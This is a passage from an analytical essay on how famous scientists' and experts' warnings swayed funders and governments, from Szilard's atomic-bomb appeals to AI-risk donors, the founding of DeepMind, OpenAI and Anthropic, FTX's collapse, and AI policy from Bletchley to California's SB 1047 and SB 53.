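The best-known experts were the least accurate about how soon the Soviets would catch up. Szilard recalls that Bush and two other eminent science administrators expected it to take perhaps 15 years, while the younger scientists said no more than five. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. If Byrnes had judged the estimates by the experts' fame, he would have believed the wrong ones.

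After the visit, Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan. 70 scientists signed the final version, and he sent it through official channels. According to a magazine investigation cited by the editors of his memoir, Groves kept it for a week before passing it to the War Department, and it never reached Truman. Szilard had got further earlier, with the help of a colleague from Kansas City.

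### What the three approaches have in common

| | Roosevelt, 1939 | Churchill and Roosevelt, 1944 | Byrnes, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Einstein, world famous | Bohr, among the most respected physicists alive | Szilard, little known outside physics |
| Relevance of expertise | Strong for Szilard, weak for Einstein | Strong on physics, weak on Soviet politics | Strong on physics, weak on Soviet politics |
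| Access | Through Sachs | Direct, half an hour and an hour and a half | Direct |
| What the listener wanted | To keep ahead of Germany | To keep the bomb British and American | To use the bomb to impress the Soviets |
| Result | A committee and $6,000 | Refusal, and enquiries into Bohr | Refusal |

The only approach that succeeded, Einstein's, offered the listener a way to do what he already wanted. Standing doesn't explain these results, since Bohr had plenty of it and fared no better than Szilard. Relevant expertise doesn't explain them either, because Einstein knew less about nuclear physics than Bohr or Szilard.

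However, the 1939 request was also by far the easiest to grant. Roosevelt could appoint a committee without giving anything up, whereas Bohr and Szilard wanted governments to change their plans for an enormous weapons project. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a convenient message from that of a small request. They show that a famous name can help gain access to policymakers, and that a great scientist can get a full hearing and still fail. They can't show how often either happens, because people remember these meetings for the bomb and the famous men involved.

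A fair count of these approaches would include forgotten ones, such as one that Szilard mentions from October 1939. He asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him graphite and felt he had convinced nobody, partly because his name was not well known. So he invited the company's director of research to lunch with Fermi. The director said he would be out of town, suggested no other date, and offered to sell Szilard the graphite instead of lending it.

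Szilard did better in Washington in the autumn of 1945, after Hiroshima had made physicists famous. The War Department wanted to rush through a bill on the control of atomic energy, and he and another physicist, Edward Condon, went to stop it. So many people wanted to meet them that they made cabinet members wait one day, senators two and congressmen three. A trade-union lobbyist told them whom to see. Several of the officials they met had their own complaints about the bill. The interior secretary's was that the War Department had taken back his copy after half a day. The physicists didn't need to persuade the chairman of the House committee, who remained hostile, because their allies held the bill up in another committee and it never reached the floor.

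## How AI-risk groups won wealthy funders

Szilard went through the White House to get $6,000, but the first groups to warn about AI raised their money from private donors. The link between belief and decision is easier to trace in donors than in ministers, because a convinced donor can write a cheque the same afternoon without a vote or a party's approval, and grant pages and tax filings often record the amount.

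### Thiel and Tallinn

Eliezer Yudkowsky had no degree and little reputation outside a few internet forums when he won the support of Peter Thiel, his best-known early backer, who had made his fortune at PayPal and as an early investor in Facebook. Thiel began funding the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name until 2013) in 2005. The next year, he, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, according to a biography of Sam Altman quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. MIRI's donor list shows more than $1.6 million from Thiel's foundation.

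It isn't clear that a warning persuaded Thiel. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to build superintelligence himself. He realised a year later that it might not be friendly, and by 2003 he thought making it friendly would be hard. Thiel, who liked ambitious technology, could have backed the institute because he feared superintelligence or because he wanted it. He was also funding research on ageing at the time, which suggests he liked projects that other donors thought odd.

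Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is a much clearer case of persuasion by argument. He came across Yudkowsky's essays online and asked to meet him in 2009. Both men told the journalist Mara Hvistendahl that they talked for about four hours in a café near San Francisco airport. Afterwards Tallinn gave the institute $5,000, and by 2019 he had given it more than $600,000.

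No famous person had recommended Yudkowsky to Tallinn. He could follow the reasoning about software on his own, and he used the conversation to test it. In the theory section's terms, he weighed the arguments directly and didn't need to estimate how often people like Yudkowsky raise false alarms.

Tallinn then used his own reputation to support the cause. In 2012 he founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and two years later he helped found FLI. Rees might well get replies from academics who would have ignored an email from Yudkowsky. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as the key funders of the field's early years.

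### Musk and the Puerto Rico conference

Elon Musk was worried about AI before FLI existed. In 2012 he met Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London AI company DeepMind, who pointed out that a dangerous AI could follow people to Musk's planned colony on Mars. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind. According to his biographer Walter Isaacson, he did so to monitor the company. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

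FLI held its first conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. It invited both people who built AI and people who worried about it, and kept journalists out. StationLM's *The Last Invention* lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, among the attendees. The conference produced an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", with no mention of extinction.

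On 15 January FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for such research. In July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid about $1.2 million of that because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover.

Musk already believed in the danger, so the conference probably did more to prompt his gift than to convince him of the risk. A donor who wants to pay for AI safety research needs researchers willing to do it, and in 2014 most of the field regarded the subject as science fiction. FLI could show him respected computer scientists who would publicly endorse the work. He might eventually have found another recipient, but it is hard to think of one that could have distributed the money to 37 teams within six months.

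### Moskovitz, Tuna and GiveWell

The largest funder of AI-risk groups grew out of research on global health charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets. Cari Tuna was planning how she and Dustin Moskovitz would give away his Facebook fortune when she got to know GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge fund analysts had started in 2007. She and Moskovitz came to rely on its research, and in 2011 they and GiveWell began looking for giving opportunities beyond global health, a project that became Open Philanthropy.

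GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky reviewed the Singularity Institute in 2012 and advised against giving to it, partly because it lacked impressive endorsements. Its supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he found no public statement by either man agreeing with the institute's specific views. From their talks at the Singularity Summit, he thought they probably disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default.

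As Goldman recommends, Karnofsky asked whether a famous donor's support showed independent agreement with the claim. He found that it didn't and gave it little weight. He also published his reasons, so this is one of the few well-documented cases in which a famous name didn't sway a funder.

After many conversations with researchers over the next four years, he changed his mind about the importance of AI and made it a priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 at first, that same year, and had strong reservations about its research. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It did so partly because a machine learning researcher it regarded as outstanding had written a very positive review of one of MIRI's papers, which influenced it more than Thiel's money had.

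Open Philanthropy's grants total far more than the earlier ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million, more than thirty times Musk's gift to FLI.

Moskovitz and Tuna didn't need to judge Yudkowsky or Bostrom, because they had already watched GiveWell handle money carefully on a subject where results are easier to measure. Trusting a reputation earned in another field carries the risk that Ballantyne describes, since being good at comparing malaria charities doesn't make someone good at predicting AI. But careful reasoning and honesty about mistakes should carry over to some extent, and Karnofsky spent years consulting people who knew the new field.

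Those people were often close to Karnofsky. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its grant page disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Both researchers were also advising Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for the disclosure, but a couple in Moskovitz and Tuna's position would have found it hard to tell how many independent opinions the advice reflected.

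### Two cryptocurrency fortunes

Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, read the same blogs as many AI-risk researchers. He gave MIRI about $760,000 in early 2018 and another $4.4 million in May 2021. That same month he gave FLI a far larger sum in Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent him half of all the coins, unasked, as a publicity stunt.

FLI valued its share at about $665 million. Selling so many coins would have driven the price down, so that figure overstates what FLI could spend, but the gift still made a small organisation one of the richest in the field. It is weak evidence of how strongly Buterin felt, because he had a windfall he didn't want, gave an even larger share to covid relief in India, and already trusted FLI. FLI announced a $25 million grants programme that July and later paid for PhD fellowships in Buterin's name.

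Sam Bankman-Fried came to fund work on AI risk through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money or time. In 2012 William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, and suggested that he might do more good by earning a lot and giving it away. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, hoping to spend at least $100 million that year on threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI. By September the fund had committed about $160 million.

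### What persuaded them, and what Yudkowsky's readers gave

| Funder | Early contact | What seems to have persuaded them | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Yudkowsky, by 2005 | Prior interest in ambitious technology | More than $1.6 million to MIRI |
| Tallinn | Yudkowsky's essays, 2009 | An argument he read alone and then tested in conversation | $5,000 at first, and more than $600,000 to MIRI by 2019 |
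| Musk | Hassabis, 2012 | Prior worry, which a book and a conference strengthened | $10 million to FLI |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | GiveWell, by 2011 | A trusted intermediary | $336 million to AI safety research |
| Buterin | Blogs on rationality and AI | Prior interest, and a windfall | Coins worth about $665 million to FLI |
| Bankman-Fried | MacAskill, 2012 | Effective altruism's arguments and people | About $160 million, for all the Future Fund's causes |

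No celebrity's endorsement seems to have been decisive in these cases. All six fortunes came from technology companies or cryptocurrency, and most of the donors had thought about AI or other unusual causes before anybody asked them for money. An endorsement might have mattered more to an equally wealthy property developer.

The table lists only people who gave. AI-risk groups must also have met rich people who gave nothing, but hardly anyone has written about those meetings. The donors' own explanations also call for some caution, because most people would rather say that an argument convinced them than that a friend did.

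Yudkowsky's supporters sometimes credit his writing with bringing in the field's money. Tallinn's case is good evidence for this, since he and Yudkowsky described the same sequence of events and his first gift followed their meeting. Buterin's case is weaker evidence, because he read widely and had many friends in the field. Thiel's case doesn't support the claim, because he began giving before Yudkowsky wrote the essays that made him well known.

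There is even less evidence that fiction won over donors. Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling in which Harry reasons like a scientist, and many readers of his website, LessWrong, say they found it through the story. In 2019 an effective altruist fund granted $28,000 to give copies to winners of mathematics olympiads, in order to attract talented students. None of the six donors in the table is known to have given because of the novel.

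His writing probably raised more money indirectly, by reaching people who went on to advise donors. Carl Shulman, for example, worked at the Singularity Institute and later advised Open Philanthropy. MIRI could learn more by asking everyone who gives over $10,000 how they first heard of it, though even if everyone answered, the survey would miss readers who joined a foundation's staff.

### The road to DeepMind and OpenAI

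Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg wanted to build AI that could match people at most tasks, and in 2010 few investors would consider it. Both spoke at that year's Singularity Summit. Hassabis has said that while preparing to meet Thiel, he learned that Thiel had been a strong chess player, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked to him about why the bishop and the knight make the game so rich. Thiel invited the founders back to present their company, and he and his firm, Founders Fund, invested about $2.25 million.

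Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder, and that they now regard this with "ambivalence or regret". According to an account in LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and won his backing there. In an interview summarised in Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Mallaby gives more of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner who championed it, and says Thiel left his partners free to make unpopular bets.

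The accounts are compatible because the founders needed both an introduction and someone at the firm to argue for them. If Nosek was already looking for AI companies, DeepMind might have reached him without the summit. But the summit, which Thiel paid for, was an unusually easy place to find investors who took superintelligence seriously. MIRI had gathered them for its own purposes but couldn't control who else talked to them.

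Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Musk because he thought Google's co-founder Larry Page was careless about the danger of AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December, with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Thiel.

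Concern about AI was a real motive for founding OpenAI, though Altman and Musk also distrusted Google and wanted to do something important. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was teasing a critic and may have exaggerated, but the emails from 2015 support the general point.

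Musk gave FLI $10 million, but OpenAI says he gave it somewhat less than $45 million, about four times as much. That makes it harder to call his conversion a success. Bankman-Fried followed the same pattern on a larger scale. FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, roughly three times what the Future Fund had committed to all its causes. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He has said he invests in AI companies to displace money from people who care less about safety.

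### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo thinks these results belong to a wider pattern he calls pessimization, in which people tend to produce the opposite of the goals they profess. One of his examples is environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power and so kept countries burning coal. He argues that people raised the alarm about AI without proposing anything concrete to do. Their listeners concluded that AI would be enormously powerful, and the energetic ones started companies.

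Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes the same process inside the companies. Researchers who had joined OpenAI to make AI safer helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Amodei pushed for larger language models, arguing partly that safety research needed stronger models to study. Another team built WebGPT, which could look things up online, and the team's leader argued that this would make models more honest. A member of that team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

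Ngo blames motivated reasoning more than bad luck. Researchers can easily imagine a future in which their own work helps, and those with good salaries and powerful friends have a strong incentive to dwell on it. One popular argument was that progress now would use up the easy discoveries and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo points out that people used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, which left few bottlenecks to slow later progress.

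He says the community, himself included, was also afraid to criticise powerful people. Years ago he voted down a post that criticised the lack of challenges to AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI, where he later worked. In the expert survey that Transformer drew on for its article about the movement, he had already complained that AI safety put too much emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals. Transformer also quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, who answered that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

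Ngo concludes that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

*Pessimization is just ordinary failure* replies that Ngo compares activists with imaginary ones who make no mistakes. Activists go where the trouble is, so they will often be present when things get worse. Opportunists also exploit any popular cause, and some businessmen used the language of AI safety to raise money from grantmakers who believed them. The essay argues that without the AI safety community, the people thinking about advanced AI would have been optimists who barely noticed the risk until it was too late. Ngo has since agreed that critics could use his concept to demoralise people.

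Commenters on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, which preceded Ngo's history of the companies, make the same point about the counterfactual. One suggests that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that telling more people how important AI is will always cause some of them to race towards it. If so, it isn't clear that anybody made a mistake, because there may have been no route with a better ratio of safety work to acceleration. Another says that many of the readers Ngo needs to convince think it's good that Anthropic exists, because it has done some high-quality safety research and would probably support a pause.

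The comment about racing supports Ngo's position more than it seems to. If warnings predictably lead people to join the race, a group has to weigh that harm before it warns a billionaire, even if it would still go ahead. It is harder to know what would have happened without the warnings. Neural networks had begun to win image-recognition competitions by 2012, and Google and Facebook were hiring the best researchers by 2014, so somebody would surely have founded a rival laboratory. The warnings probably affected when that happened and who ran it, but they are much less likely to have determined whether it happened at all.

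The head of CeSIA partly accepts the argument, but he thinks awareness does harm mainly when advocates have nothing specific to ask for. He thinks they now have plenty to ask for, such as enforcement of European rules and testing before a model's release. The 2015 conference fits his view, since it gave Musk research to fund but offered no policy to support and nothing to stop him from starting a company.

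*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* blames incomplete persuasion for Musk's decisions to co-found OpenAI and later start another AI company, xAI, even though he believed that AI was dangerous. On this view, powerful people need to understand why the problem is hard, as well as that it is serious. Ngo lists persuading the American government to take advanced AI more seriously among the strategies that may repeat past mistakes. The reply to Ngo defends this strategy as one of the few ways to restrain companies like xAI, which don't care what the AI safety community thinks of them.

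Unlike a donor, a government can pass a law that binds every company. But it can also build AI itself, as Roosevelt's government built the atomic bomb, and a minister who remembers only that AI will decide the balance of power might want to do so.

### FTX's collapse

For most of 2022, Bankman-Fried's wealth was good publicity for effective altruism. He drove a modest car, promised to give away nearly everything and appeared on magazine covers. That March, MacAskill messaged Musk to introduce Bankman-Fried, who was interested in helping Musk buy Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" The messages became public in a lawsuit a few months later.

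FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, after customers discovered that it couldn't return their money. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

After FTX went bankrupt, groups that had taken Sam Bankman-Fried's money had to account for it. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety group, said it would return $1.25 million. FTX's administrators asked CAIS about the $6.5 million it had received in the months before the bankruptcy, and the charity that housed MacAskill's organisation agreed to pay back about $27 million. Other researchers lost grants they had planned around.

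The fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange was some evidence about the judgment of effective altruism's leaders, though not about whether AI is dangerous. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of these leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct, yet the leaders had praised him. People who had relied on them to judge who was trustworthy had good reason to rely on them less. The damage should have been smallest for claims that people could check for themselves.

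The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists soon after the collapse. Their satisfaction with the community had dropped by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, but remained fairly high at about 7.5. Roughly three in ten said they had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. The survey probably missed people who had already left in disgust.

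Effective altruism had less reputation to lose outside the movement. Rethink Priorities had estimated in spring 2022 that only a few per cent of American adults knew what it was, and later surveys found that most people had never heard of it. Even a large fall in its standing among those who knew the name would hardly show in a national poll.

Politicians and their staff are a different audience, which the national surveys couldn't single out. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", while Silicon Valley places them just to the right of the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. This can't all be due to FTX. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included people with ties to effective altruism, fired Altman and had to take him back within days. By then journalists were also reporting that the movement's donors paid for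 AI fellows in Congress. A survey of congressional staff in October 2022, repeated a year later, could have shown how much the movement's reputation suffered before the OpenAI scandal.

In the Gates matching experiment, a respected donor's name drew gifts mainly from people who knew his record. Bankman-Fried's name must likewise have done the most harm among the funders, journalists and officials who followed the field closely, and these were also the people AI-risk groups most needed.

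### The funders by 2026

Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky, whom he once paid. According to a recording obtained by the Washington Post, he said in a September 2025 lecture that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, someone "like Greta or Eliezer". Gizmodo found this funny because Thiel had helped Yudkowsky get started. Karnofsky had rightly doubted in 2012 that Thiel's money meant he agreed.

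Tallinn is still a donor and gives far more than he used to. He reported about $51 million in grants for 2024, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of advisers recommends who gets the money. In December 2025, a few months after Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller, MIRI opened its first public fundraiser in six years. It asked for $6 million, and Tallinn's fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. If MIRI asks donors whether they had read the book, the fundraiser could provide better evidence of how much Yudkowsky's readers donate than anything from the years of the Harry Potter story.

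Moskovitz and Tuna are still among the field's largest funders, but they have become more selective. In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that the couple would stop funding several kinds of work, and LessWrong's parent organisation was among the groups that lost their support. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants used up his attention, energy and political influence and damaged his reputation. Because the couple supplies so much of the field's money, their wish to avoid embarrassment can determine which groups survive. CAIP, an advocacy group, closed in 2025 after its donors lost interest. A year later Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argued that many people at AI safety research organisations would achieve more by founding or joining groups that recruit and train others.

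Some people who started out in the field now control large sums themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, runs an investment firm called Situational Awareness. According to Ngo, the firm recently put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production, which would speed up AI development.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is Anthropic stock. If they keep the pledge and give much of the money to AI safety, their gifts could exceed everything Thiel, Tallinn and Musk have given. A group that wanted to campaign against Anthropic would then have trouble finding a large donor without a stake in the company, since Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in it in 2021.

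## Prominent warnings and government decisions on AI, 2014 to 2026

Musk also took his fears to politicians, for several years without success. Since then Nobel laureates, company heads, a British prince and a resigning employee have made similar appeals, and governments have sometimes acted soon afterwards. But striking new AI models tended to appear in the same months, and these might have led governments to act even without the appeals.

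### Hawking and Musk, 2014 to 2017

Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was probably the most famous scientist alive, but he was a cosmologist, so in Ballantyne's terms he was trespassing. That May, though, he had written a newspaper article about the danger with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Hawking mainly asked people to take the subject seriously, which didn't require ministers to make any decisions.

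Musk wanted AI to be regulated and raised this privately with President Obama. "Obama got it," he told his biographer, Isaacson, but Musk realised that it would never be a high enough priority for the president to act. Musk may have overestimated how far he had persuaded Obama. In a 2016 interview with Wired, Obama said he had told his national security team not to worry as much yet about "machines taking over the world" and to focus on hostile groups breaking into computer systems. A White House report that October concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because industry experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away. The White House gave more weight to specialists than to a famous businessman, which is generally sound, though the specialists' estimate now looks too long.

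In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. He proposed a regulatory agency that would first find out what companies were doing and write rules later. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that he would suggest regulation before anybody knew what they were dealing with. Within days Mark Zuckerberg called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was limited. Governors who followed the exchange would have seen a disagreement between two famous businessmen, neither of them an AI researcher. No state set up the kind of agency Musk proposed in the years that followed.

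In November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI, and a co-founder of OpenAI testified. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players that spring, which gave senators a reason besides the warnings to be curious about AI.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. A week after GPT-4's release, FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, who had registered his own AI company two weeks earlier. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

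Hinton left Google at the start of May. On 24 May Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and his office said they had discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The government had said very little about such threats in its policy paper on AI eight weeks earlier. CAIS published the extinction statement on 30 May, and in early June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

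The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests.

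Several governments with no special interest in these warnings also acted that spring. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT over privacy, and China published draft rules that largely concerned what chatbots could say. The surveys of local American officials showed support for regulation rising among people no campaign had briefed. Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April, before Hinton left Google and the company heads came to Downing Street. ChatGPT therefore best explains why so many governments acted in 2023.

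The popularity of a chatbot that writes school essays does less to explain why Britain worried about losing control of machines, since it would more naturally have led to a summit on cheating or jobs. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, connected the two in a widely read Financial Times essay in April 2023, which called for a slower race to "God-like AI". In June the government put him in charge of its AI taskforce, which grew into the AI Safety Institute. This is one of the few cases in which a public warning visibly led to a government role for its author, though Hogarth was already well known in British technology and might have got the job anyway.

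Sunak also had his own motives. A summit gave Britain a role between Washington, Brussels and Beijing, and it cost little. Shortly before it opened, he said in a speech that humanity could, in the worst case, lose control of AI completely, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Biden's staff had been working on AI policy since before ChatGPT was released. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it gave him more to worry about.

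The warnings and the decisions also had a common cause. Hinton said that the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people. If the same models alarmed both Hinton and Sunak, they would have spoken up at about the same time even if neither had heard of the other. A researcher who counted warnings and decisions month by month would find that they rose together, and could easily overestimate how much the warnings influenced the decisions.

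By 2023, governments could try the technology for themselves, and AI specialists had replaced Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as the most prominent people warning about it. Either change could explain the greater response that year.

### Critics, and what lasted

Some researchers thought the warnings misdirected governments. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, responded that the pause letter distracted people from harms AI companies were already causing. Other critics doubted the company heads' motives. Altman asked the Senate in May to license powerful models, while OpenAI was lobbying the European Union for a weaker AI Act.

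In the autumn Chuck Schumer, then leader of the Senate's Democrats, invited company heads and experts to a series of private forums. At the first he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone present raised a hand, including Musk and Zuckerberg. Another forum, in December, dealt with doomsday scenarios. One witness, Omaar, worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023), she compared talk of "God-like AI" to earlier fears that a particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Because experts disagreed about whether superintelligence was a threat and policymakers couldn't tell who was right, she suggested an institute to watch for signs of human-level AI and plan a response.

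She also illustrates how reputations get attached to claims. To show that experts had indulged the fear of CERN, she cited a paper by "a Nobel-prize winning nuclear physicist". Francesco Calogero had accepted the 1995 Peace Prize on behalf of Pugwash, the disarmament organisation he ran, but had not won a Nobel Prize for physics.

Congress passed no law, and Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its staff and its testing work, so Sunak's decision has lasted longer than Biden's. A later government would have had to close an organisation to reverse it, whereas Trump needed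 only a signature to end Biden's order.

In 2023, some people who shared the concern about AI already feared that the warnings were coming too soon. If AI caused no catastrophe within a few years, politicians who had spoken about extinction would look foolish, and advocates would find it harder to win them back when the danger was greater. Others answered that AI would keep becoming more impressive, so nobody would remember the warnings as silly. In August 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The label "Doomer" grouped Hinton with people who predict the end of the world on a fixed date, and officials could use it to dismiss the warnings without discussing them.

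### Two California bills

In 2024, California legislators had to choose between famous experts who disagreed about SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers if a model caused mass casualties or comparable damage.

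| | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun |
| Companies and their heads | Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Others | More than 100 employees and former employees of AI companies, and more than 100 people in film and television | Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |

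Li, a Stanford professor who built the image collection that helped start modern AI, argued that the bill would hurt universities and developers who share their models freely. Hinton and Bengio called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Most of the opponents had money at stake. Li's start-up had taken investment from Andreessen Horowitz, and LeCun worked for Meta. Musk's reasons for supporting the bill were less clear, because it would have applied to both his company and OpenAI, which he was suing.

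Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size, although a small model could be dangerous and a large one harmless. He then asked Li and two other experts to lead a group on what the state should do instead. This is good evidence that he trusted Li, but he may have chosen her because she already agreed with him. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and had said before the veto that the bill might chill the industry. Because there were experts of similar standing on both sides, a governor could pick the ones whose advice suited his state's economy.

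Exactly a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It dropped the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for disasters. Li's group had recommended greater openness, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Hinton and Bengio were no less worried than before, and the governor was the same, so the smaller request can explain why he signed this bill and not the earlier one, but their standing can't.

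The whistleblower protections in SB 53 can be loosely traced to a warning. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies not to punish staff who spoke publicly about risks. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. Most of the signatories were unknown, but they described a problem that a legislator could fix with a clause. SB 1047 already contained similar protections by then, so the letter may have helped keep them in later bills rather than inspired them.

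### Royals, a bestseller and a senator

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The new signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. None of these four knew more about AI than a typical legislator, but Bannon and Rice could each tell their own party that concern about superintelligence was not limited to the other party.

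The United States government imposed no restrictions in response to the statement. Seven weeks later, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge states' AI laws. No known government decision resulted from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or its endorsements either.

The best candidate for a traceable effect of expert warnings is their influence on Senator Bernie Sanders. In a 2025 speech to the Senate, which GovInfo reproduces, he said that "some very knowledgeable people" believed a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, and complained that Congress hardly discussed it. He gave the speech before both of the events that alarmed Washington in 2026. He doesn't claim to understand the technology, so he seems to have taken the danger seriously because experts did. But Sanders has criticised billionaires for decades, so he was already receptive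 to a warning that Silicon Valley might destroy the world.

Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* describes a panel at which Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI well above Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate for extinction. Another panellist, the AI researcher David Krueger, said three years of warnings had produced little government response.

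In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also pause training above 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Biden's order had only required companies to report training above ten times that level. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill resembles FLI's statement but is stricter because its ban on superintelligence is permanent. Both versions went to committees, where they remained.

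### Mythos and the order Trump cancelled

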